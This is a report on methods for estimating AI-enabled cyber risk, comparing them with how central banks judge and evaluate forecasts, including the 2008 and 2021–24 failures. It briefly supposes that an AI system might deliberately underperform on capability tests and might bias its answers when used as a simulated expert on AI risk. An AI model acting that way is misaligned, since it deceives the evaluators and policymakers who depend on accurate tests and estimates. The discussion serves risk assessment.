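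The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, of whom nine took part. They estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine models, which covers extortion attacks on small firms. Experts should arguably give wider ranges when their best guesses are further from everyone else's, so the researchers calculated the correlation between the two for each expert. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. One expert's estimate with AI help was only a third of the baseline, possibly because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate however difficult the benchmark task was.

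The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Part of the reason may be that a probability, unlike the number of attackers, cannot exceed one.

### Experts simulated by a language model

For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues used simulated experts. They gave Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary security specialists and had it answer as each of them. They prompted it to analyze the benchmark task, make a first estimate and check the range before giving a final answer. They used only one round because a second had made little difference in early trials. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

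Human and simulated experts both estimated the probabilities and quantities in a model of extortion attacks on small firms. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and always within 15%, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when quantities are multiplied together. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is about 37 times too low. The gap between the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk reached more than a factor of ten, and nobody knows which group was closer to the truth.

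The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. The human estimates became more uncertain for questions about abilities beyond any existing system, but the simulated ones did not. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system, although they were told in the prompt that it could do everything the weaker one could.

With the best AI systems of autumn 2025, which newer ones have since overtaken, estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine models. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. Estimates were higher still for a system that could solve every task on both benchmarks. In some models, AI raised risk mainly by increasing the number of attackers, and in others mainly by raising their chance of success or the damage they did.

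In the remaining two models, state espionage and extortion of large firms, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools could slow attackers down or mislead them. But part of the fall came from the shape of their ranges. A PERT curve that runs from 10 to 60 and peaks at 20 has a mean of 25, while one with the same peak that runs from 15 to 25 has a mean of 20. If the wide curve is used for the baseline and the narrow one for attacks with AI, the modeled risk falls by 20% even though the best guess is still 20. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often replaced a wide, lopsided baseline range with a narrower, more symmetrical one.

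They advise against basing decisions on the exact figures but think the models can help set priorities. Even comparisons between the nine models need care, because the simulated experts may underestimate quantities by more in some scenarios than in others.

The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues raises the further problem that the estimates of AI risk come from the same kind of system that poses the risk. A more capable system might recognise the purpose of the questions and bias its answers. Policymakers may also trust simulated experts less than human ones, even if the forecasts are equally good. The practical argument for using simulated experts is that few people know enough about both AI and cybersecurity, and that nine models with several factors and capability levels need thousands of estimates.

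### Bayesian networks

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose the second method, which uses a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each node is a variable with a probability for each of its possible states, and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. Defences can be nodes too. In their example, the quality of AI-written text and the strength of email filters both affect the chance that an employee opens a malicious message.

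An invented example shows why the arrows in a network matter. Suppose an AI system's ability is equally likely to be high or low, and each of two steps in an attack succeeds with probability 0.8 if ability is high and 0.2 if it is low. Each step succeeds half the time overall, so a modeller who treated the steps as unrelated would put the chance of both succeeding at 0.25. The correct figure is 0.34, the average of 0.64 and 0.04, because high ability helps with both steps.

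The network can also update on evidence. If an investigator learns that the first step succeeded, the probability that the system's ability is high rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The probability that the second step will succeed then rises from 0.5 to 0.68. In the same way, a user can work back from a harmful outcome to the conditions that most likely led to it.

Many of the probabilities in such a network would still come from experts. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting each opinion as if it were a small set of data. An expert's estimate of 20% with a weight of ten counts as two successes in ten trials. If incident records later show 12 successes in 30 cases, the combined estimate is 14 in 40, or 35%. The opinion matters less as data accumulate, whereas an add-factor in a central bank's model stays until someone removes it.

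The two methods overlap, since Murray and colleagues also express their scenarios as Bayesian networks, though they use the networks mainly to multiply a chain of probabilities. Their models leave out defenders' responses and assume that attackers have already got past any safeguards on the AI system. The scenario method is better for putting a dollar figure on one kind of attack and finding its bottleneck, while a broader network is better for studying how a new defence, or an unexpected jump in AI ability, would affect several risks together.

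A broader network also needs many more probabilities. A node with two states and three parents, each also with two states, needs eight probabilities, one for each combination of the parents' states. With ten parents, it needs 1,024. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

So far, only the scenario method has produced estimates. Jackson and colleagues experimented with small networks and published one as an illustration, without a finished risk estimate. They acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning an AI system's test results into probabilities. They cite studies of ship collisions, chemical plant accidents and ecological damage as evidence that networks can work with little data. But AI systems change much faster than ships or chemical plants, so researchers would need to revise a network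 for AI risk far more often.

### When errors move together

Murray and colleagues ask for the probability of each step in a chain given that the one before it succeeded. These conditional probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps are related. The problem is that experts who have overestimated how much AI helps with one step have probably overestimated the others too, because they are working from the same few benchmarks.

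If the error in each of the three probabilities in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a logarithmic scale, each probability has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 2.3 of the truth. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so their combined standard deviation is 0.5 × √3, or about 0.87, and the 90% interval for harm extends by a factor of about 4 on either side of the central estimate of $60 million. If the errors always move together, they don't cancel, so the combined standard deviation is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5, and the factor is about 12.

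| Correlation between errors | Factor either way | 90% interval for annual harm | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2 | $14 million to $250 million | $87 million |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | $8 million to $450 million | $127 million |
| 1 | 11.8 | $5 million to $710 million | $185 million |

Correlation widens the interval and also raises the mean, because upward errors add more dollars than equally likely downward errors remove. A regulator comparing expected harm with a limit of $100 million could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the correlation, which the experts may never have discussed. The figures are approximate because a probability cannot exceed one, which rules out some of the largest upward errors. The gap between the factors widens quickly in longer chains, and with six steps they would be about 7.5 and 140.

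Drawing all the values from one expert at a time captures the correlation that comes from some experts being more pessimistic than others, but not mistakes that all of them share. The simulation also treats the errors in any one expert's answers as unrelated.

Most other work has the same weakness. The workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues reports that most current models assume independence with little justification, even though an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also finds that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge neglecting correlation between the stages of an attack. Estimating the correlations would take a lot of work because five factors form ten pairs and ten factors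 form 45, and experts would have to supply most of those numbers as well.

Testers may fail to bring out an AI system's full ability, because they did not try hard enough or because the system deliberately underperformed. Every estimate based on the test will then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that a model that included this possibility would be more sensitive to it than to any other factor.

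### Checking the estimates

Central banks have an advantage over AI risk modelers because they can see from past forecast errors which errors tend to occur together. Staff can also rerun a model without their adjustments and see later whether the adjustments helped. Removing the judgment from an AI risk model, by contrast, would leave little more than the baseline. Anterola and colleagues had to choose their own illustrative attack volumes and success probabilities for cyberattacks, to be used until better estimates exist. When they applied the same structure to biological risks, they found too little evidence to set any figure.

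Some predictions can be tested without waiting for a catastrophe. One of the cyber models predicts a substantial rise in extortion attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve every task on BountyBench. Murray and colleagues think the rise should be large enough for security firms to see in their data. If the firms saw no rise, that would count against the model, but a rise would be harder to interpret because AI systems, attackers and defenders would all have changed in the meantime. Murray and colleagues also want to publish predictions before experiments that measure uplift, so that nobody can adjust the model to fit the result.

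Modellers would need tests that cover a whole chain of steps to learn whether the errors in several steps are correlated, because an experiment on one step cannot show this. Anterola and colleagues cite one such test, in which AI systems attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. A modeller could predict the overall success rate from estimates of the separate steps and compare it with the result. Attacking a simulation is different from attacking a real company, but a large gap between the predicted and actual rates would still show that the estimates do not combine as the modeller assumed.

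Jackson and colleagues suggest borrowing further tests from earlier work on Bayesian networks. Reviewers could ask whether a network matches known patterns of attack, whether it leaves out important variables, and whether its results agree with other measures of risk. They could also give the network only the evidence available before a known incident and see whether it would have predicted what happened. This last test is the closest to how a central bank evaluates its past forecasts.

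For now, the models' comparisons are more trustworthy than their dollar figures. Two models may produce different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguard first. If a modeller has overstated harm by the same factor with and without AI, the threefold increase in the example is still correct. An error in the estimated effect of AI would not cancel out this way, and experts have less evidence for that effect than for any other part of the model.

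## Whether judgment improved central bank forecasts

Unlike AI risk modellers, central banks can measure what judgment adds to a forecast. They can run a model without human judgment on the data available at the time of an old forecast, then compare its accuracy with that of the forecast they published. So far, the results favour judgment for forecasts of the next few months, but much less so for forecasts two or three years ahead.

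### The Bank of England against four rivals

The Bank of England's January 2026 evaluation compares the Bank's forecasts since 2015 with four alternatives. The first is an autoregression, which predicts each variable only from its own last one or two values. The second is a Bayesian vector autoregression (BVAR), which predicts 20 variables together from their past values and keeps its estimates close to simple starting assumptions to avoid fitting noise. The third is COMPASS, the Bank's structural model, without later adjustments or input from other models. The fourth is the average of outside forecasters. Staff re-estimated the models for every quarter, using only data available at the time.

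The evaluation measures accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. The table shows each rival's error divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank was more accurate.

| Variable and rival | Current quarter | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: autoregression | 3.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
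| Inflation: BVAR | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Inflation: COMPASS | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Inflation: outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Output growth: autoregression | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Output growth: BVAR | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Output growth: COMPASS | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Output growth: outside forecasters | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage growth: autoregression | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
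| Wage growth: BVAR | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Wage growth: COMPASS | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Unemployment: autoregression | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Unemployment: outside forecasters | – | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

For inflation and output, the Bank's forecasts were far better than the models' for the current quarter and about as good two years ahead. Its labour market forecasts were weaker. An autoregression using only past wage growth did as well as the Bank at nearly every horizon.

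The Bank also overpredicted unemployment at every horizon. In 2015–19 its forecasts were too high by an average of 0.4 percentage points one year ahead and 1 point three years ahead. In 2015 the Bank's own evaluators had reported a bias in its unemployment forecasts. Its two-year-ahead wage forecasts were 0.8 points too high on average in 2015–19 and 3.1 points too low in 2022–25. The autoregression's forecasts were too low by almost the same amount in the later period, so judgment probably didn't cause that error, but it didn't correct it either.

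*Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind the evaluation, tested whether the Bank's earlier revisions to a forecast predict its final revision. If staff respond fully to each piece of news, earlier revisions should not predict the final one. For unemployment they did, and the evidence was stronger for the Bank's forecasts than for those of the simple models. This is consistent with the habit that worried Bernanke, of changing a forecast in small steps when the news justifies a large one.

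### Where the Bank's advantage came from

A published forecast can be more accurate than a model's because staff have more information about the present, know of events the model omits, or predict the next few years better.

The evidence is strongest that judgment improved forecasts by adding knowledge of the present. Abiry and colleagues ran COMPASS twice for each past inflation forecast, once on its own and once with the staff's near-term figures and the Bank's conditioning assumptions. On its own, its errors were 59% larger than the Bank's two quarters ahead and 20% larger one year ahead. With the extra inputs, the gap fell to zero at two quarters and 1% at one year. Almost all of the Bank's advantage at one year therefore came from these inputs, and very little from later adjustments by staff and the MPC.

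Part of what looks like a gain from human judgment comes from fresher information and better statistical models. The inputs include market prices for energy as well as the staff's figures. Staff also build their near-term figures from monthly data and surveys, while the rival models use only quarterly data. Outside forecasters, who also use fresh data, were about as accurate as the Bank.

The Covid pandemic is the clearest example of staff having information that a model lacked. In 2020 staff knew that the government had shut down whole sectors of the economy, which no equation fitted to earlier data could have shown. According to the Bank's evaluation, staff judgment made short-term output forecasts much more accurate in this period.

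Similar knowledge made the unemployment forecasts worse. The government was paying the wages of workers whose firms had no work for them. Staff were right that this scheme mattered, but the Bank's forecasts assumed it would end on the announced date. The government kept extending it, and the expected job losses did not arrive. The Bank's typical error for current unemployment was 0.2 points in both 2015–19 and 2022–25, but 0.8 points over the whole decade, so the pandemic years must account for most of the error.

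There is less evidence that judgment improved forecasts two or three years ahead. COMPASS with the staff's inputs had inflation errors 9% smaller than the Bank's at two years and 8% smaller at three. Taken at face value, this means the Bank's other models and later judgments made the forecast slightly worse. But it is probably fairest to treat the two as equally accurate, because the comparison rests on 35 overlapping forecasts at two years and 31 at three, and the inflation surge of 2022 dominates them. The comparison also uses the version of COMPASS that the Bank adopted in February 2025, whose treatment of energy staff had improved because of that surge. Staff could withhold later data from the model, but its design still reflected what they had learned about which parts of the economy it needed to include.

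Coroneo's independent test shows that the answer depends heavily on the period. She compared the Bank's inflation forecasts for 2014 to 2023 with those from an autoregression and a "random walk", which assumes inflation will stay where it is.

| Average absolute error (percentage points) | Bank | Autoregression | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–18, one year ahead | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 2014–18, three years ahead | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
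| 2019–23, one year ahead | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| 2019–23, three years ahead | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.6 |

In the calm years the Bank's forecasts were clearly better than the autoregression's even three years ahead, but the advantage at that horizon disappeared in the turbulent years. The Bank's longer forecasts stay close to the 2% target, and inflation was low and stable in the calm years, so forecasting 2% every quarter would have achieved much of the same success without any insight into the economy. Coroneo also cites a study by Groen, Kapetanios and Price, who found that the Bank beat statistical models of inflation between 1997 and 2006. They gave judgment much of the credit, but most of that period was also calm.

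One medium-term judgment does seem to have helped. In 2023 and 2024 the MPC raised its inflation forecasts because it expected wage and price increases to fade more slowly than the usual models implied. The Bank's forecast for inflation at the end of 2024 rose from 1.4% in February 2023 to 2.5% in August and 3.1% in November. The outcome was 2.5%. Energy prices and interest rates also changed between these forecasts, so the MPC's judgment does not explain the whole movement, but the Bank reports that such judgments reduced its errors on average. The MPC drew on its run of past errors and on a second model, the Bernanke–Blanchard model, in making this judgment.

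The Bank cannot yet say how much each judgment has improved or worsened its forecasts. Abiry and colleagues write that staff intend to record and evaluate judgments more systematically. Until they do, the comparison with COMPASS combines the effects of the MPC's adjustments, the staff's adjustments and the output of a dozen other models.

### Federal Reserve staff against private forecasters

The best-known American evidence compares two groups of forecasters who both use judgment. *Federal Reserve Private Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (Romer and Romer, 1996) compares forecasts that Federal Reserve staff wrote between 1965 and 1991, and kept secret for five years, with those from three commercial sources, two of which were surveys of many forecasters. The journal version is *Federal Reserve Information and the Behavior of Interest Rates* (2000).

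Romer and Romer asked whether private forecasters would have gained from seeing the staff's numbers. They estimated the equation

private forecaster's error = *a* + *b* × (staff forecast − private forecast).

If *b* is zero, the staff forecast adds nothing useful to the private one, and if *b* is one, the best forecast is the staff's. For example, if a private forecaster expects inflation of 4% and the staff expect 5%, then with *a* at zero and *b* at one, inflation will on average turn out to be 5%. Beyond the current quarter, the estimates of *b* for inflation were typically between 1 and 1.5. They stayed near one when Romer and Romer left out the sharp fall in inflation of the early 1980s, and the staff kept their advantage when their forecasts were a month older than the private ones.

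The advantage was smaller than this suggests. Binder and Sekkel report that the staff's mean squared errors were around 25% lower at most horizons, so their typical error was about 13% smaller.

Romer and Romer doubted that early access to data explained the result, since the staff see most figures only a few days before the public and their advantage lasted for many quarters. They also doubted that the staff were benefiting from inside knowledge of interest rate decisions. Interest rates take most of a year to affect inflation, but the staff's forecasts were already more accurate one or two quarters ahead. Romer and Romer concluded that the staff, with far greater resources, were probably better at interpreting information that everyone had.

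Others explain the staff's advantage differently. According to Binder and Sekkel, Christopher Sims found tentative support for two explanations, that the staff knew more about likely policy and that they collected better information on prices. Peek and colleagues showed that confidential reports from bank supervisors could have improved private forecasts of inflation and unemployment. If these explanations are right, the advantage came mostly from the staff's access to information.

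The Federal Reserve's advantage over private forecasters has since shrunk. D'Agostino and Whelan found in *Federal Reserve Information During the Great Moderation* that between 1992 and 2001 the advantage held only for inflation and only over very short horizons. Hoesch and colleagues, in a 2020 study that Binder and Sekkel describe, found that it had vanished for every variable and horizon in recent years, and suggested that this was because the Federal Reserve now tells the public more. Publishing more should remove an advantage based on private information, but not one based on skill at interpreting data. The decline therefore counts somewhat against Romer and Romer's explanation that the advantage came from such skill, although private forecasters may also have become more skilled.

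The American survey evidence is more useful for comparing judgment with models. Coroneo cites Ang, Bekaert and Wei, who found that surveys of forecasters predicted US inflation better than statistical models did, and Faust and Wright, whose work supports the view that surveys are hard to beat in real time.

### Policymakers against staff

Policymakers often change the forecasts their staff give them. In a 2008 study, Romer and Romer compared the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee with those of its staff from 1979 to 2001. They found that the committee added no useful information and suggested that it take the staff forecast as given. Christina Romer later told the Minneapolis Fed that the study was a "first pass" at the topic with limited data.

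A later paper, *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited* (Binder and Wetzel, 2018), found that policymakers did improve on the staff forecast in more recent years, and that they improved on it more when the economy was weak or uncertain. This fits the British experience of the pandemic, when people knew things that past data did not contain. It also fits Kishor's finding, reported by Binder and Sekkel, that the staff's advantage over private forecasters before 1991 disappears if recessions are left out.

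In Canada, the policymakers' inflation forecasts have been more accurate than the staff's, but their forecasts of output growth have not. The comparison slightly favors the policymakers because they publish some weeks after the staff present their projections, and in the meantime they receive new surveys of firms and households. This extra information should improve a forecast even if the committee has no special insight.

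Policymakers may want something other than accuracy from a forecast. Ellison and Sargent suggest that the American committee's forecasts describe a bad case that it wants to guard against. Kourentzes and Fildes point out in *Beyond the Numbers* that a published forecast can also serve as a signal, as the MPC's apparently did when it adjusted its figures to comment on market interest rates. They add that people introduce bias even without policy aims. In experiments and company data, forecasters give the wrong weight to the information they have, and Kourentzes and Fildes expect economists to do the same with newly released figures. That is a reasonable guess, but the company study they cite is about sales promotions.

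### Which advantages an AI risk assessor could have

An AI developer can know more about the present than any outsider because it can test unreleased models and watch how people use the released ones. A government institute with early access shares some of this knowledge, much as the Federal Reserve learns from its bank supervisors. But this knowledge is mostly about the AI system. A forecast of harm also needs a monthly count of attempted attacks, which neither the developer nor the institute has.

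Developers also know their own plans, which no model built on benchmark scores would include, such as when a new system will be released, who will have access and which safeguards will be in place. The British unemployment forecasts show the danger of relying on such plans. A developer whose forecast assumes that a safeguard will be ready at launch should give a second estimate that assumes it will be late.

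Better medium-term forecasts are the hardest advantage to claim. Even with decades of data, the Bank of England forecast inflation two or three years ahead only about as accurately as an autoregression. An assessor judging the effects of AI systems that do not exist yet has much less evidence. Murray and colleagues therefore seem wise to have chosen a 12-month horizon for their cyber models, though even that may be too long for a field that changes faster than the economy.

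Assessors could test whether their judgment helps by comparing it with a simple extrapolation. Someone who forecasts when AI will reach a certain benchmark score can also record the date that a straight-line extension of past scores would give, and later compare the errors. This does not work for forecasts of harm, because there is no long series of past harms to extend, but assessors can still keep each version of an estimate. With the IDEA protocol, for example, researchers can check whether discussion helped by comparing the experts' first and second estimates with any answer that later emerges. A developer could do the same by saving its technical staff's estimate before managers revise it. Binder and Sekkel noted in 2023 that no one could compare the MPC with its staff in this way, because the Bank of England did not publish a separate staff forecast.

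## The forecast failures of 2008 and 2021 to 2024

A few bad years account for most of the error in a central bank's record. According to the Bank of England's evaluation, its typical error in forecasting inflation a year ahead was 0.6 percentage points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25. The recession of 2008–09 and the inflation that followed the pandemic produced some of the worst misses of the past twenty years. Central banks later published accounts of both episodes, which make it possible to separate bad luck from fixable faults, though not cleanly.

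### The recession of 2008

In October 2007 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York forecast that the US economy would grow by 2.6% in 2008. It shrank by 3.3%. *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter 2011), the bank's own account, compares this miss with forecast errors from 1986 to 2006. Those errors implied a 70% chance that growth would be between 1.3% and 3.9%.

The unemployment forecast had a larger error. In April 2008, four months into the recession, staff underestimated the unemployment rate at the end of 2009 by 4.4 percentage points, or more than six million unemployed people. Past errors implied a 70% chance that the forecast would be within 0.7 points. If errors were normally distributed, one this large, six standard deviations from zero, would almost never occur. Potter considers unemployment the better test because statisticians barely revise it. Their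 early estimates of growth in 2008 were only mildly negative, so the growth forecast looked more accurate at the time than it does now.

Staff saw a danger of recession and took it more seriously than most private forecasters did. But they had in mind a mild recession like those of the previous two decades. They did not put the chance of a recession as deep as the actual one above 15% until November 2008. The economist Robert Barro, who sat on the bank's advisory panel, then pointed out that US share prices had fallen about as far as share prices had in countries that suffered depressions. Taking that into account raised the estimated chance to about a half.

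Others in the Federal Reserve were no quicker to recognize the recession. At its September 2008 policy meeting, with the insurer AIG in trouble, one speaker expected "a period of quite slow growth", according to the transcript quoted in BloombergQuint's *Why So Many Economic Forecasters Missed the Great Recession*.

The Bank of England's growth forecasts for two years ahead tended to cluster around 3%, the average rate between 1997 and 2007. *Evaluating forecast performance* (2015), by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Office, found this pattern in forecasts made until 2013, long after the economy had stopped growing at that rate.

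### Why judgment did not make up for the models

Potter names three mistakes. Staff found no convincing evidence that houses were overpriced, so they played down the risk of a large fall. They paid too little attention to new kinds of mortgage lending, partly because they assumed that financial markets were efficient. Although they understood from mid-2007 that a financial crisis was possible, they did not work out until 2008 what it would do to jobs and output. He attributes all three mistakes to complacency after two decades of stability.

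The long calm also explains why nobody noticed the gap in the models. Potter told commenters on his article that the financial shocks between 1986 and 2006 had little visible effect on output and employment. A model without banks therefore fitted the data about as well as one with banks, and a forecaster who tested both would have had no reason to prefer the more complicated one.

Judgment is supposed to cover what a model leaves out, and some people did raise doubts. In June 2005 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, challenged an assumption behind the New York Fed's research on house prices. But staff wanted convincing evidence of a bubble before they would change the forecast, and Potter now thinks they should have required much less. A fall in house prices could belong among the forecast's risks without being likely.

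In 2012 the Bank of England's Court of Directors commissioned a review from David Stockton, a former research director at the Federal Reserve. He focused mainly on the years after the crash, when the MPC repeatedly forecast more growth and less inflation than occurred. *Forecast errors* (Broadbent, 2013), a speech by an MPC member, quotes his main findings. The forecasts were "noticeably worse than prior to the crisis" and marginally worse than those of outside forecasters. The Bank blamed events such as rising commodity prices and the euro crisis. Stockton broadly accepted this but doubted that it explained why the errors were repeatedly in the same direction. He suspected inertia in the forecast process or a fault in the framework behind it.

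Stockton also criticised the MPC for not analysing its errors systematically and quantitatively, as Investment Week's *BoE review highlights weaknesses in forecasting ability* reported. The Bank of England's *Response of the BoE to the three Court commissioned reviews* lists his proposals. He wanted the forecast and its models to include more detail about the financial sector, and the Bank to look more than three years ahead, far enough to see large imbalances build up and unwind. The Bank agreed to work on the first proposal but kept longer-term risks out of the formal forecast for the time being. Stockton had judged the process "fundamentally sound", so the Bank had little reason to redesign it from scratch.

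The Bank of England replaced its main model with COMPASS in 2011. The econometricians David Hendry and John Muellbauer write in the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* that the old model failed badly in 2007–09. COMPASS also left out the ways in which credit and asset prices affect spending, and the Bank's own research in 2015 showed that it performed badly on the crisis too. It also lacked a detailed treatment of energy, which was the most important omission a decade after its introduction.

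### Splitting the inflation error

In August 2021 the MPC forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return towards 2% by the end of 2023. Instead it reached 11.1% in October 2022. It averaged 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast.

To find out why, Bank staff reran the old forecast, replacing one assumed path with the actual one and leaving the other assumptions unchanged, and measured how much closer it came to the outcome. They started with energy prices. For the third quarter of 2022, the forecast had assumed a gas price 77% below the actual one. Using the actual energy prices raises the forecast for the peak by about 4 points.

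Staff next looked at foreign firms' export prices, which the Bank forecasts itself. Shortages after the pandemic had pushed these prices up by more than staff expected. This explains nearly 1 point, assuming the usual rate of pass-through to British shops. But firms passed on more of the increase than usual, and faster. Staff estimate from a close look at goods prices that this added another 2 points.

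| Source of the error at the peak | Size (points) | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | about 4 | A conditioning assumption |
| Global export prices, usual pass-through | nearly 1 | The forecast for the world economy |
| Global export prices, extra pass-through | about 2 | A relationship in the models |
| Remainder | about 1 | Unclear; possibly how firms and workers react to high inflation |

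Markets had expected Bank Rate to rise by 0.45 points, but the MPC raised it by 5.15. The higher rates held inflation down somewhat, so the other causes must together account for a little more than 8.2 points.

The models underestimated how much foreign export prices would feed into British consumer prices, so a forecaster who had known every foreign price in advance would still have missed the 2 points from extra pass-through. The Bank groups this effect with that of the export prices themselves under "global factors", which makes the two sound equally unforeseeable.

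The split also depends on which model staff use for the rerun. Suppose they forecast inflation of 3% on the assumption that energy prices stay flat, but energy prices double and inflation reaches 9%. If their model adds 0.3 points for every 10% rise in energy prices, the rerun gives 6%, and energy explains half the error. If staff first re-estimate the model with the new data and it now adds 0.5 points, the rerun gives 8%, and energy explains five-sixths. The new model gives a better account of what happened, but using it attributes 2 points of the error to bad luck with energy prices when they came from the original model's underestimate of the effect of those prices.

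Staff calculated the 4-point energy figure with the 2025 version of COMPASS, which has an improved treatment of energy. In a separate exercise, they ran the actual paths for energy, interest rates, the exchange rate and government finances through the August 2021 models, which is the fairer test of what those models could have predicted.

### The errors that kept coming

Inflation fell from late 2022, but it stayed above most of the forecasts the MPC had made two or three years earlier. Over the period since August 2021, inflation was on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than the two-year-ahead forecasts, and wage growth was nearly 3 points higher.

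Correcting the conditioning assumptions explains little of these errors, and for some forecasts it makes them larger. After the forecasts of November 2021 to August 2022, energy prices fell further than the Bank had assumed. That should have left inflation below the forecast two years later, but inflation was above it.

The later errors are therefore more revealing than the larger one at the peak. When forecasts made in different quarters, using different energy prices, all miss in the same direction, the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as how the model links wages and prices.

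Second-round effects seem to have caused a large part of the forecast errors. The Bernanke–Blanchard model suggests that they were adding nearly 1 percentage point to inflation by late 2023. Staff also expected global export prices to fall for longer than they did, which added about 0.5 percentage points to the two-year errors. The economy also had less spare capacity than the MPC thought, so firms and workers were better able to raise prices and wages.

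The Bank's evaluation cites a test for weak links of this kind by Kanngiesser and Willems. They checked whether inflation tended to exceed the forecast when staff had correctly predicted a rise in wage growth, which would suggest that the forecast understated how much wages feed into prices. For forecasts from 2011 to 2024, they found this pattern two to three years ahead. The result depends on which years are included, and a third factor could have pushed up both wages and prices, so it can help identify links to examine but proves little on its own.

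In 2022–25, a simple autoregression's inflation forecasts for two years ahead were too low by an average of 3.9 percentage points, the same as the Bank's.

Hendry and Muellbauer argue that older data would have helped. When critics challenged the Bank to test its model on the 1970s, it replied that the period was not relevant, although that decade also had a war, an energy crisis and workers who demanded compensation for higher prices. Hendry and Muellbauer's preferred model, which draws on more than a century of data, captured the surge of 2022 well. It then forecast too much inflation for 2023, partly because it assumed that wages would compensate for 80% of the rise in prices, when they compensated for only 60%. The longer history allowed the model to include the missing wage response, but did not establish how strong that response would be.

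They also blame the way most such models pull forecasts back towards a fixed long-run average. Suppose a model expects growth to close half the gap to an average of 3% each year, but the true average has dropped to 1%. With growth at 1%, the model forecasts 2% for next year and 2.5% for the year after. Its forecasts will stay too high until someone lowers the 3%. The UK's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, overpredicted growth in output per hour in this way for a decade. Hendry and Muellbauer cite a version of such a forecast that adapts to recent data and would have cut the typical error by 75%. A model that adapts this quickly will also react to more false alarms.

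### Forecasters who erred together

Bernanke's team found that the Bank of England's forecasts worsened in 2021 and 2022 about as much as those of the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the other central banks it studied, and other British forecasters. In a number of European countries, inflation was higher and the forecast errors were larger. The New York Fed's forecasts before the 2008 recession had likewise stayed close to the Blue Chip consensus, an average of forecasts from over 50 business economists. Broadbent counted more than 70 forecasts of British productivity growth made after 2008 and found that all but three were too high.

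Bernanke attributes the shared forecast errors of the 2020s mainly to global shocks, which is reasonable given the size of the energy shock. He adds that any faults in method must have been common to central banks in general. This second point makes the first less reassuring, because institutions that use similar data and models and read each other's forecasts will all miss together whether or not the event was predictable, so their shared errors cannot show whether it was.

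Averaging such forecasts does not help much either. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair of errors has correlation *ρ*, their average is only as good as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, 50 forecasters are equivalent to 1.24 independent ones, and adding more would never raise that number above 1.25.

Between 2010 and 2014, the Bank of England forecast its own inflation two years ahead less accurately than the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Sweden and New Zealand forecast theirs, after the Independent Evaluation Office adjusted for how much inflation varied in each place. Five years is a short period, but the gap suggests that global shocks do not fully explain the Bank's errors then. Federal Reserve policymakers kept expecting a faster US recovery than occurred, according to a study by Lansing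 and Pyle reported in Financial Advisor. According to Liberty Street Economics' *Forecasts of the Lost Recovery* (2018), the New York Fed's structural model predicted growth in those years considerably better than the policymakers' median forecast, and about as well as private forecasters.

### Whether anyone could have known

Broadbent defends forecasters by arguing that we only observe the crises that people failed to foresee. If investors had seen the crash of 2008 coming, they would have sold early and there might have been no crash. He would call a forecast a mistake only if someone could have identified the fault when it was made. By that standard, nobody should blame the MPC for failing to foresee in August 2021 that gas price forecasts would be off by a factor of four. The defence is weaker for 2008, when forecasters missed the recession "despite the numerous signals that were available",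 as Potter said in a later speech, *Models only get you so far*.

Broadbent extends the defence to repeated errors. When the economy shifts, a forecaster cannot tell at first whether a bad result is a blip or a lasting change, and the best forecast gives some weight to both. Successive forecasts will therefore be wrong in the same direction for a while, even if the forecaster does everything right.

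The argument is correct, but it limits how long the errors should last. Suppose forecasters give a 10% chance that wage behaviour has changed. Their quarterly errors average zero if it has not and 1 point if it has, with a standard deviation of 1 point in either case. Each error of 1 point then multiplies the odds of a change by about 1.65. The probability of a change rises to 45% after four such errors and 86% after eight. Forecasters who still think the change is unlikely after two years of such errors are learning more slowly than their data allow.

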